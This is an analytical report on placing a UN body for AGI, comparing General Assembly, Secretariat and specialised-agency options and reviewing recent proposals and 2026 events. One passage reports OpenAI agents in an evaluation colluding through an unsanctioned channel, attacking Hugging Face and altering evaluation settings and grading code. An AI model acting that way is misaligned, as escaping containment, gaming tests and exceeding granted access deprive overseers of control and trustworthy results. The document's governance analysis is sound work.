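# Where a UN body on AGI should sit: the General Assembly, the Secretariat or a specialised agency

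## The three places in the UN system and what each allows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. States have not agreed on a definition. Several groups have still proposed that the United Nations set up a permanent body for AGI, though none exists. Such a body could legally sit in one of three places. It could come under the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. It could be an office in the Secretariat, the staff that the Secretary-General heads. Or it could be a specialised agency alongside the UN, with its own treaty, members and budget. Its placement would determine who chooses its head, who approves its budget, which states belong to it and whether it could make binding decisions or carry out inspections.

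Most UN work on AI addresses the subject as a whole. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group convened by the Secretary-General, covers biased algorithms, surveillance, disinformation, energy use, jobs, autonomous weapons and development. People who want a separate body are concerned with a narrower set of harms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning, though it discusses "advanced" AI (highly capable and general-purpose systems) rather than AGI. Such systems could help people build chemical or cyber weapons, and accidents with them could do serious damage far from the developer. Because both the products and the damage cross borders, a state may be unable to protect even its own population by regulating at home. A government that expects strategic gains from AI also has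 a motive to regulate lightly.

The remedies differ too. Participants in IDAIS, a series of meetings between AI scientists from China and Western countries, have called for model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires", meaning agreed danger signs that trigger a response. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also calls for developers to make a high-confidence safety case before they deploy any model above set capability thresholds. An office for AI and development would have little use for these measures.

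These points support creating particular tasks more than creating a separate body. The same general-purpose models serve harmless and dangerous uses, and a body limited to AGI would first have to settle where AGI begins. Capability thresholds avoid that problem, because a tester can check for a listed capability without deciding whether a system is "general". A separate body could also add one more partial mandate. The UN AI Advisory Body found that many UN entities already touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively.

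### The tasks, from lightest to heaviest

What a body must do largely settles where it can go. The possible tasks form a rough ladder:

1. Assessing evidence. Experts survey what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, and publish the result. States need do nothing in response.
2. Convening states. Governments meet, compare their rules and tell each other about incidents.
3. Setting standards. The body writes safety rules for states or companies to adopt.
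4. Certifying systems. The body, or auditors it approves, tests a model or a developer against the standard and grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Inspecting and enforcing. Inspectors check on the spot that a state or company is keeping its promises (verification), and somebody imposes a cost on those who break them.

The order follows published lists fairly closely. Ho and colleagues start with building consensus, move on to setting standards and helping states apply them, and end with audits, licences and control over inputs such as computing power. The 2023 interim version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* sorts its proposed functions by institutional "hardness", beginning with regular assessments, perhaps every six months. Institutions have been proposed at every level. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites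 a mapping of 47, with purposes ranging from scientific consensus to the enforcement of restrictions. In practice, states have gone much less far, and Natorski describes what they have so far accepted on AI as soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

There is disagreement about how far the UN should go in governing AI. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) advises any UN institution to keep to building norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone, arguing that the UN has little capacity for technical oversight in a field where most of the companies are American. More money could partly remedy a lack of staff and knowledge. The legal limits are harder to change, and they differ between the General Assembly, the Secretariat and a specialised agency.

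### Under the General Assembly

Article 7 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, establishes six principal organs, including the General Assembly and the Secretariat, and allows for subsidiary ones. Article 22 lets the Assembly create the subsidiary organs it deems necessary "for the performance of its functions". The Assembly sets up these bodies by resolution, without a treaty and so without ratification by national parliaments. It created both the Scientific Panel, which is the UN's expert panel on AI, and the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance.

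Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions" need two thirds, including budgetary questions and recommendations on international peace and security. If all 193 members voted yes or no, creating an AGI body would take 97 votes, but funding it from the UN's own budget would take 129. Sponsors who presented AGI as a threat to peace might need 129 votes from the start. Members often decide without a vote. According to training slides from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the Assembly's budget committee (the Fifth Committee) aims for consensus, and a United Nations review of Charter practice records that the Assembly adopted every budgetary resolution from its 1989 session to its 1994 session without a vote. That record is three decades old, but it shows why a determined minority can matter more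 than the voting thresholds suggest.

The Assembly generally cannot order states to act. Under Articles 10 and 11, it may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, but it must refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security on which "action" is necessary. A resolution that told governments to license AGI developers would therefore be advice. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Legal Options Available to the UN General Assembly* (2021) states that the Assembly cannot pass legally binding resolutions or enforce its recommendations, though it has the advantage that no state holds a veto there. This is slightly too sweeping, because members must pay the share of the UN's expenses that the Assembly assigns them under Article 17, and a member two full years behind loses its vote under Article 19. But this exception concerns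 only the UN's internal affairs. An organ that exists to help the Assembly perform its functions has no evident basis for demanding entry to a data centre, and would have to rely on the consent of the state concerned.

Binding force has to come from elsewhere. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 29 allows the Council to create subsidiary organs. An inspectorate under the Council is thus legally conceivable, but any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto it. Giving the Assembly itself more power would require a Charter amendment ratified by two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members. The few amendments so far entered into force between 1965 and 1973 and mainly enlarged two councils and adjusted voting rules to match.

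The resolution that founds a subsidiary organ can settle who appoints its head. The Secretary-General usually appoints the heads of UN funds and programmes, according to *The UN System Organizations*, from the jobs site UNjobnet. This is a weak source, but it is the nearest general guide. Money can come from the regular budget, which all members must pay into (assessed contributions), or from voluntary contributions, which donors often tie to a purpose.

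UNCITRAL's *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System* recently worked through this same choice for a planned centre to advise poorer countries on investment disputes. The paper from the UN's trade law commission surveyed 74 entities. Twenty-eight drew at least part of their money from the regular budget, 40 worked inside the UN system on other funds, and six operated outside it. Governments wanted the new centre inside the system at no cost to the regular budget, and they would probably want the same for an AGI body. But relying on gifts makes long-term planning hard. One subsidiary organ, the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, relies largely on support from Türkiye, its host. The Assembly created it by resolution in December 2016, and it has operated since 2018. An AGI body could start about as fast on the same terms, but it might then have to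 assess companies from the country whose government funds it.

### In the Secretariat

The Secretariat consists of the Secretary-General and the staff (Article 97). The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can block a candidate. The Secretary-General appoints the staff under the Assembly's regulations (Article 101). An AGI office in the Secretariat would need no separate founding vote, as long as it fell within a task that the Assembly or another organ had already given the Secretary-General. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles AI for the UN today, is part of the Secretariat.

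Member states have their say through the budget. According to the page on the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, Rule 153 of the Assembly's procedure bars the Assembly from voting on a resolution that will cost money until the Fifth Committee has had the chance to state the resolution's effect on the budget. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), an expert committee, also examines the request.

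The Pact for the Future shows that the Assembly can adopt a mandate within days of receiving the draft, but that the staff to carry it out may come months later and in much smaller numbers than requested. The Pact is a broad agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact, which led to the UN's present AI bodies. After months of consultations, the Assembly's president submitted the draft on 20 September 2024, the Secretariat announced the next day that it would cost money, and the Assembly adopted it on 22 September. The Secretary-General then asked for about $8.5 million for 2025, including $3.3 million for the Compact. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions reviewed the request post by post in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), dated 16 December. For example, it advised the Assembly to refuse four of the six new posts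 for policy planning in the political affairs department.

Legally, an office of this kind can study, advise and run meetings, but it has no authority over states. Its concerns can reach the Security Council through the Secretary-General, who under Article 99 may bring to the Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. Article 100 formally protects the office's independence by barring staff from taking instructions from any government and committing governments not to try to influence them.

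### As a specialised agency

Under Article 57, a specialised agency starts as a separate organisation, which governments establish by treaty with "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. It is then linked to the UN by a relationship agreement, a contract that covers matters such as reports, attendance at each other's meetings and cooperation between staff. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), whose 54 members the Assembly elects, concludes a specialised agency's agreement, and the Assembly approves it. Under Article 59, the UN must also, where appropriate, initiate negotiations among states to create any new specialised agency that its economic and social aims require.

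There are 15 specialised agencies, including the civil aviation organisation ICAO and the telecommunication union ITU. *Agencies of the United Nations System* stresses that they have their own member states, governing bodies and executive heads. UN organs do not govern them directly, but may ask for reports, recommend coordination and comment on their administrative budgets.

A treaty lets the founders design almost everything. Most agencies give each country one vote, but the International Monetary Fund weights votes by financial contribution, and states with large AI industries might ask for something similar. The tourism agency admits private companies as members, and the labour organisation seats employers and workers beside governments. The founders can also set pay. UNCITRAL points out that the World Bank and the Monetary Fund stay out of the UN's common salary system so that they can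 compete with private employers for specialists. This freedom may matter a good deal for a body that must hire people whom AI companies also want.

Above all, a treaty can require the states that ratify it to accept standards, certificates and inspectors on their territory. Because it binds only those states, an AGI treaty without the United States and China would leave most of the relevant laboratories beyond its reach.

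Treaties are also slow. The International Criminal Court's statute took about four years to enter into force after its adoption, not counting the negotiation. States can set up interim bodies to shorten the wait. They created a preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, and it had a provisional secretariat within about a year, although the treaty is still not in force. The UN Secretariat can also serve as a temporary secretariat, as it did for the climate convention, so creating an office there does not rule out a later treaty body.

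### Why the IAEA is something else

Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model for AI. Despite its name, the IAEA is a related organisation, not a specialised agency. It is a treaty body that cooperates with the UN under an agreement outside Articles 57 and 63. UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a guide from the UN's procurement portal, classes it this way, and so does UNCITRAL. Ho and colleagues name three precedents for an AI governance organisation: ICAO, a specialised agency; the IAEA, a related organisation; and the Financial Action Task Force, which is outside the UN system. Mixing these types does no harm to their analysis of what such a body would do, but it gives no guidance on where to place one.

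The explanation is partly procedural. The relationship agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), does not cite Articles 57 and 63. An advisory committee to the Secretary-General negotiated it with the IAEA's preparatory commission, and the IAEA's General Conference and the UN General Assembly approved it in October and November 1957, with no part for ECOSOC in the approval. The other reason is the IAEA's subject matter. Article 57 concerns economic and social work, while the IAEA also checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Under the agreement, it reports non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and must give the Council information and assistance on request.

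In practice, the IAEA differs little from a specialised agency. It is autonomous, as the agencies are, and sends its budget to the Assembly for comment much as they do. The UN directory puts the chemical weapons and test ban organisations in the same class as the IAEA, which suggests that verification bodies tend to end up there, though the class also includes the World Trade Organization. For AGI, the distinction matters most if the body is to have the strongest powers. An organisation that wrote safety standards for AI in commerce and public services would easily fit Article 57's definition of a specialised agency. One that verified limits on dangerous systems would look more like arms control, and its founders would want it to report directly to the Security Council. The IAEA's agreement with the UN is the obvious precedent for that.

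| | Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | Office in the Secretariat | Specialised agency | Related organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The General Assembly, by resolution | The Secretary-General, within the mandates and money that the Assembly grants | States, by treaty; ECOSOC and the Assembly then agree the link to the UN | States, usually by treaty; the Assembly then approves the link |
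| By what vote | Simple majority, or two thirds if it is an "important question"; two thirds for regular-budget money | No separate vote on the office; two thirds for regular-budget money | Each state ratifies for itself; simple majorities in ECOSOC and the Assembly for the link | Each state ratifies for itself; simple majority in the Assembly for the link |
| Who appoints the head | Whoever the resolution names, usually the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | The agency's own members, as its treaty provides | The organisation's own members, as its treaty provides |
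| Who pays | All UN members through the regular budget, or donors, or both | All UN members through the regular budget, sometimes with gifts | Its own members, plus gifts | Its own members, plus gifts |
| Who can leave | A state may give up any seat it holds but stays in the Assembly; the Charter has no withdrawal clause | No state, since an office has no members of its own | Any member, on the terms of the treaty | Any member, on the terms of the treaty |
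| What powers it can hold | Study, convene, recommend; inspect by consent | Study, advise, run meetings; warn the Security Council through the Secretary-General | Whatever its members accept, including binding standards and inspection | The same, with reports to the Security Council if the agreement provides for them |

### Five tests for a placement

Legitimacy depends on who is represented and whether those who don't take part accept the results. The UN has an advantage in representation. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all rich democracies, took part in every one, while 118 took part in none. All 118 have a vote in the General Assembly, which would create the organ and decide who sits on it. The organ itself need not seat every state; the Scientific Panel, for example, has 40 experts. Broad representation does not guarantee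 acceptance, because the governments and companies that build the systems may not read a report even if every state can comment on it.

Speed covers both the time it takes to set up a body and the time the body then takes to make and revise decisions. Setting up a body quickly helps little if each new standard takes years, and Ho and colleagues expect rapid progress in AI to make it difficult for standards to keep up.

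Expertise here means the ability to attract people who understand frontier systems and to get them access to the models. It depends partly on pay and recruitment rules. Article 101 of the Charter puts competence first in hiring UN staff but also asks for wide geographical representation, and AI specialists are unevenly distributed around the world.

Budget is a question of reliability as much as of size. Compulsory dues are steadier than gifts, at least when members pay them.

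The remaining test is the political effect on member states, meaning what they must do, reveal or give up, and how much say they get in return. A state can ignore a recommendation from an Assembly organ with little consequence, but it must pay its share of the organ's regular-budget funding for as long as it belongs to the UN. Governments choose whether to join a treaty body and may leave on the agreed terms, but while they are members they may have to admit its inspectors.

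## The proposal for a UN agency for AGI, and the earlier advice to begin with an office

Two documents have shaped the discussion of a UN body for AGI. In September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body recommended a small office in the Secretariat and advised against creating an agency yet. In May 2025, nine experts reporting to a council of former General Assembly presidents called for a study of an AGI agency. The experts proposed much more demanding tasks than the Advisory Body had, but wrote almost nothing about where in the UN the new bodies would sit.

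### The report to the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, formed in 1992, consists of all the Assembly's former presidents and meets once a year. The writer David Wood likens it to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can delay laws, while the Council is not a UN organ and has no power over any state.

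In autumn 2024 the Council met in Seoul and heard Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation in Washington. According to Glenn's *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024), the former presidents planned a statement on AGI that would lead to a special session of the Assembly. Glenn chaired the expert panel that wrote it. The other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had also sat on the UN AI Advisory Body. All of them served in a personal capacity, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

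The Dutch edition of the report by the Council (UNCPGA), *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, reprints the panel's terms of reference. Under those terms the members had to stress the urgency of the matter, and the Council had already described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. The call for a session was therefore part of the panel's commission rather than the result of comparing a session with other routes.

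The panel argued that states should act before AGI exists, because all nine members thought it might well arrive within the decade. They also held that companies and governments were putting speed ahead of safety, that a loss of control might be irreversible, and that national and international rules take years to build. The members thought that only the UN seemed well placed to include every country. That is a reason to work through the UN, but it applies equally to an Assembly organ, a Secretariat office and an agency.

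The special session would be a debate. The Security Council or a majority of members (currently 97 states) can request a special session under Article 20 of the UN Charter. The panel wanted the session to consider four proposals.

A Global AGI Observatory would track research and development and warn states early of dangers. This is the least demanding of the tasks, and either an Assembly organ or a Secretariat office could do it using published information. The panel wanted the observatory to draw on the Scientific Panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. It did not explain why the Scientific Panel could not do the tracking itself.

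Certification is the least developed of the four. Under that heading, the panel printed only one sentence on the need for robust governance, which repeats an earlier passage almost word for word and describes no scheme, probably because of an editing error. Glenn (2025) described the system in a set of slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*. It would identify good practice and certify AGI for its security, development and use. Certifiers would verify that an AGI system was aligned with human values, stayed under control and did not deceive people. They would need reliable tests for those qualities, but the panel believed that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the most serious risks with high confidence.

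The third proposal was a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves the details to later protocols. It would sort AGI into tiers of risk and require stronger international action for the higher tiers. The panel suggested standards, licences, joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI, and red lines or tripwires on development.

The panel was cautious about the agency. It asked only for steps to investigate whether a UN agency was feasible, ideally through an expedited process, and assigned the agency no tasks. It mentioned that others had suggested something like the IAEA, and warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. The panel was less guarded in its conclusion, where it listed a dedicated agency among the parts of its plan, as if the study had already favoured one, and wrote that the whole framework must be enforceable.

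The panel did not say whether the agency should be a specialised agency or a related organisation, who would choose its head, how states would pay for it, or who should carry out the study. Its comparison with the IAEA does not settle the legal form, because the panel was comparing functions. The proposed tasks give more guidance. An observatory, and perhaps a voluntary certificate, could come under the Assembly or the Secretariat, but compulsory licences and enforceable red lines would need a treaty.

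Some news outlets took the report for an official UN position. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* said the United Nations had issued a warning, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* described a cautionary statement by the United Nations. Both outlets named the Council but treated it as the UN itself. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) records that the panel had formally submitted its report to the Assembly's president. States could consider the report, but they had not voted on it. The Millennium Project has probably added to the confusion by offering governments briefings on "the UN AGI report".

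### The open letter and the survey behind it

Eight months before the panel reported, the Millennium Project and two partner organisations had been more specific about legal form. Their open letter of September 2024 to the Assembly's incoming president, Philémon Yang, had 230 signatures from politics, business and academia. Angelica (2024), who advises the Millennium Project and disclosed this, described the letter in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. The signatories wanted an Assembly resolution to create a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. The convention could then lead to "a specialized agency" for AI in all its forms.

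If the signatories meant "specialised agency" in its legal sense, they set out a complete route from resolution to treaty to agency, but that agency would cover all AI. By the following May, the panel had narrowed the convention to AGI and proposed only a study of "a UN agency" in place of the specialised agency. It did not explain either change.

The Millennium Project also surveyed people on what kind of institution they preferred, and published the results as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). It used a "real-time Delphi", an online questionnaire that participants can revisit until the deadline to read other people's comments and change their own answers. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The organisation's national branches and other contacts recruited the participants, who were therefore not a random sample. People from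 65 countries took part. Of the 338 who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. Participants rated how effective each of five governance models would be, on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

| Model | People who rated it | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems that carry out set functions | 179 | 90 | 35 |
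| A UN AGI agency in the lead, with some functions left to the ITU, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme | 184 | 85 | 45 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 84 | 46 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, under a treaty giving members equal access | 180 | 75 | 64 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 78 | 49 |

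The Millennium Project published these favourable ratings as 51, 47, 45, 42 and 41 per cent. The top two should be 50 and 46, because it added up rounded figures. The ratings were close, with a UN-led arrangement coming within five people of first place and within one person of a model in which nobody would own AGI. The organisation later said 335 participants had "assessed" the models, but that figure is close to the number who signed in, and fewer than 200 rated any one model.

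We can learn little about placement from the ratings, because no option distinguished an Assembly organ from a Secretariat office or a specialised agency, and the earlier questions were about what a UN AGI agency should require, which presupposed that there would be one. Those questions did include a fairly definite division of labour, in which governments would license non-military AGI systems and the UN agency would certify the governments' licensing procedures. Military systems would be outside the agency's remit. It would need fewer inspectors than an agency that examined every model, but its certificates would be only as reliable as the national regulators behind them.

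Participants disagreed about the UN as well. One called it the only feasible location for global AI governance, while another wrote that few people would take it seriously. In a longer comment, a participant wrote that the UN could help build consensus and set standards but is not currently equipped to monitor and enforce them worldwide. The low score for separate AGI and narrow-AI divisions is also relevant to the case for an AGI-only body. Several commenters expected the boundary to be hard to draw and the two divisions to quarrel over it. Yet on another question, 49 per cent gave a score of nine or ten out of ten to making a clear distinction between governing AGI and governing narrower AI. People may support the distinction in principle but doubt that an organisation can be built around it.

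### What has become of the proposals

In late 2025 Glenn hoped to finish everything within three years. His review for the Council of Presidents the following May, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), still describes the special session as something member states might request. It presents the feasibility study as a possible draft resolution, which would create another "committee of the willing" to look into a "UN AI/AGI Agency". One panel member, José Villalobos, was leading work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, on a draft treaty covering both AI and AGI. The Millennium Project published a 169-page book, *Future AI–AGI* (The Millennium Project, 2026), that August.

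The definition of AGI also shifts in Glenn's review. The Council had told its panel to concentrate on AGI that did not yet exist. Glenn now divided AGI into three stages, the earliest being systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and noted that some people thought this stage had already arrived. His definition of it is close to the one the panel used. If an agency were founded on that definition, the systems it covered might already be on sale. An agency founded on the later stages, when systems rewrite their own code or escape control, might have nothing to supervise until it was too late.

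The Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, is the obvious UN body to watch for such developments. In a message that Glenn quoted, Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI and said that academics, as well as members with industry ties, resisted discussing loss of control. Fair Observer's opinion piece *The UN's New AI Panel* urged the Assembly to follow the AGI panel's plan instead. The resistance did not, however, stop the Scientific Panel from releasing a brief on AI safety and loss of human control by September.

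Governments came closest to taking up the agency study on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing of companies' models before deployment and for independent evaluation. It also calls for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

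The signatories named tasks, which the AGI panel had not done for its agency. Of these tasks, verification most clearly points to a treaty, though the passage does not mention AGI or specify a legal form. The signatories also had political standing that the panel lacked. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that twenty-two political leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

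### Why the Advisory Body preferred an office

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended a "light, agile" office in the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, rather than an agency. Its task had included considering the functions, form and timing of an agency. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who convened the body, had earlier said that he would react favourably to a new AI agency and had suggested the IAEA as a model, as ABC News recalled in *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

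The UN AI Advisory Body's reasons for starting with an office, in paragraphs 180 to 189 of its final report, are mainly about coordination. It had proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a training network, a fund and a framework for data. One office could support all of these with lower overheads than several organisations. In the Secretariat, the office would be connected to the whole UN without belonging to any one field, which mattered because the members expected AI to affect nearly every human activity. It could borrow staff from the specialised agencies and use funding and administrative procedures that states had already negotiated. The members also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically do within a year.

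This is a good case for a coordinating office. The suggested first-year work included recruiting the scientific panel, reporting to states every quarter and drawing up a list of governance risks. The policy dialogue would begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries. None of this involves testing a model or inspecting a developer. The point about ready-made funding was somewhat optimistic, since the Assembly's budget advisers closely examined new posts for the Pact for the Future that same autumn.

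The members argued against an agency in one short paragraph, number 181. From their consultations they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They did not estimate the cost there or say which governments had objected. Their conclusion applies only to an agency with strong powers. Paragraph 181 does not assess a cheaper kind of specialised agency, one that would write safety standards and employ experts but not inspect anyone.

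Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the Advisory Body, said at the launch that the UN did not need an agency for now but might one day. The recommendation is therefore compatible with a feasibility study. The Advisory Body deliberately focused on near-term risks and opportunities, which explains much of why its advice differs from the AGI panel's.

### The thresholds and the events of 2026

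In paragraphs 195 to 210, the Advisory Body described what might change its mind. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with the very powers it had declined to recommend. Its tasks could include issuing safety standards, monitoring systems that might threaten international peace, investigating incidents and verifying that states kept their obligations. The members suggested three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

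- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

These were examples, and the members left any decision to states. They also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. Yet the precedent they cited for gradual progress, limits on chemical weapons, began with a convention in 1899 and led to the present treaty only in 1993.

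The strongest evidence on containment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation calculated scores, rather than at stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents went on to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code.

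One could argue from the Advisory Body's wording that the thresholds have been met. The Advisory Body set the threshold at a "prospect" of uncontainable systems, and in the July incident a leading developer failed to contain agents it was testing. The agents also coordinated in large numbers by means that OpenAI had not approved. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which fits the July incident. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 listed superintelligence among the risks, as a development that could become difficult to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel's report also found rapid progress in reasoning, coding and science.

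The opposing case is that one failure of containment, however alarming, does not show that people cannot contain such systems. OpenAI might have prevented it with better isolation. California alleges roughly this in its lawsuit, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit also shows that domestic law can address such events to some extent. Investigators knew whose agents these were and could reconstruct much of what they had done, so traceability did not fail either. And listing superintelligence as a risk is different from finding signs of it in a particular system.

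As worded, the containment threshold has been met. The Advisory Body set it low because it feared a late response. The July incident is not evidence that untraceable systems are in use. The evidence on superintelligence is harder to judge because the Advisory Body never said which qualities would count as signs of it. A feasibility study could start by turning the Advisory Body's phrases into usable tests.

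By then Guterres had moved towards stronger oversight without returning to the proposal for an agency. On 16 September 2026 he argued that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Six days later, in his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, he asked states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "supported by credible and independent oversight", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). He also wanted the leading AI countries to share information on safety risks and cooperate on testing. In Barbados on 23 November he added a deadline, urging states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

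He did not say where the oversight should sit. An office in the Secretariat could evaluate models that companies chose to hand over. Overseeing models that a company or its government would rather withhold would require a treaty between states. Guterres will not lead that negotiation, since his term ends on 31 December 2026.

The Advisory Body's other objection, the lack of appetite among member states, now applies less to some governments and more to the United States. The 22 leaders who signed the September call want to explore an institution. But President Donald Trump told the Assembly the next day that his country "totally rejects" any globalist plan for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That month he also brought together leading technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly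 on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His government has cut its UN funding and left several UN agencies. A majority of states could still order a feasibility study over American opposition, but an agency with the powers described in paragraph 195 would need the consent of the governments whose companies it would check, and the United States is refusing.

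## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, created by the General Assembly

The General Assembly has already created two AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it appointed the Panel's members over American objections. These bodies are the closest there is to a working test of placing an AGI body under the Assembly, but they cover only the two lightest tasks, assessing evidence and convening states.

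### What resolution 79/325 allows

Both bodies are based on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which is less than four pages long. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly then appointed. He could not propose UN employees, or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. He also had to balance regions and genders and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest throughout their terms.

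The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its task is to synthesise existing research, so the resolution does not commission it to test models itself. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may write that a method of controlling AI systems fails, but not that states should ban the systems that rely on it. The co-chairs can appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. However, governments have no right to amend the reports, and the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) confirms that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

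The Dialogue has a more limited mandate. It meets for at most two days a year, alongside another UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. For each session, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also seek "common understandings" on priorities among governments, which is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiated result.

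The preamble confines both bodies to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) applied this strictly in its *Preliminary Report*, leaving out autonomous weapons and treating the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate wherever the military domain was concerned. This would be a serious gap in a body for AGI, because the same model could find software flaws for a hospital's security staff or for an army's cyber unit, and the Panel could assess only the civilian use. According to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Guterres himself went beyond this limit at the Dialogue's opening session, where he called for controls on AI and spoke of civilian chips moving to the battlefield.

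Placing a body under the General Assembly does not require excluding military AI, since the Assembly may discuss peace and security. A resolution founding an AGI body could leave out the recital, but whichever governments wanted it in 2025 would probably want it again.

### Twenty-one months to a first report

| Step | Date | Months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which promises both bodies | 22 September 2024 | 0 |
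| The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| The Assembly appoints the Panel's members | 12 February 2026 | Nearly 17 |
| The Panel first meets | March 2026 | About 18 |
| The Panel releases its preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 21 |
| The first Dialogue meets in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 |
| The Panel releases its first thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | 24 |

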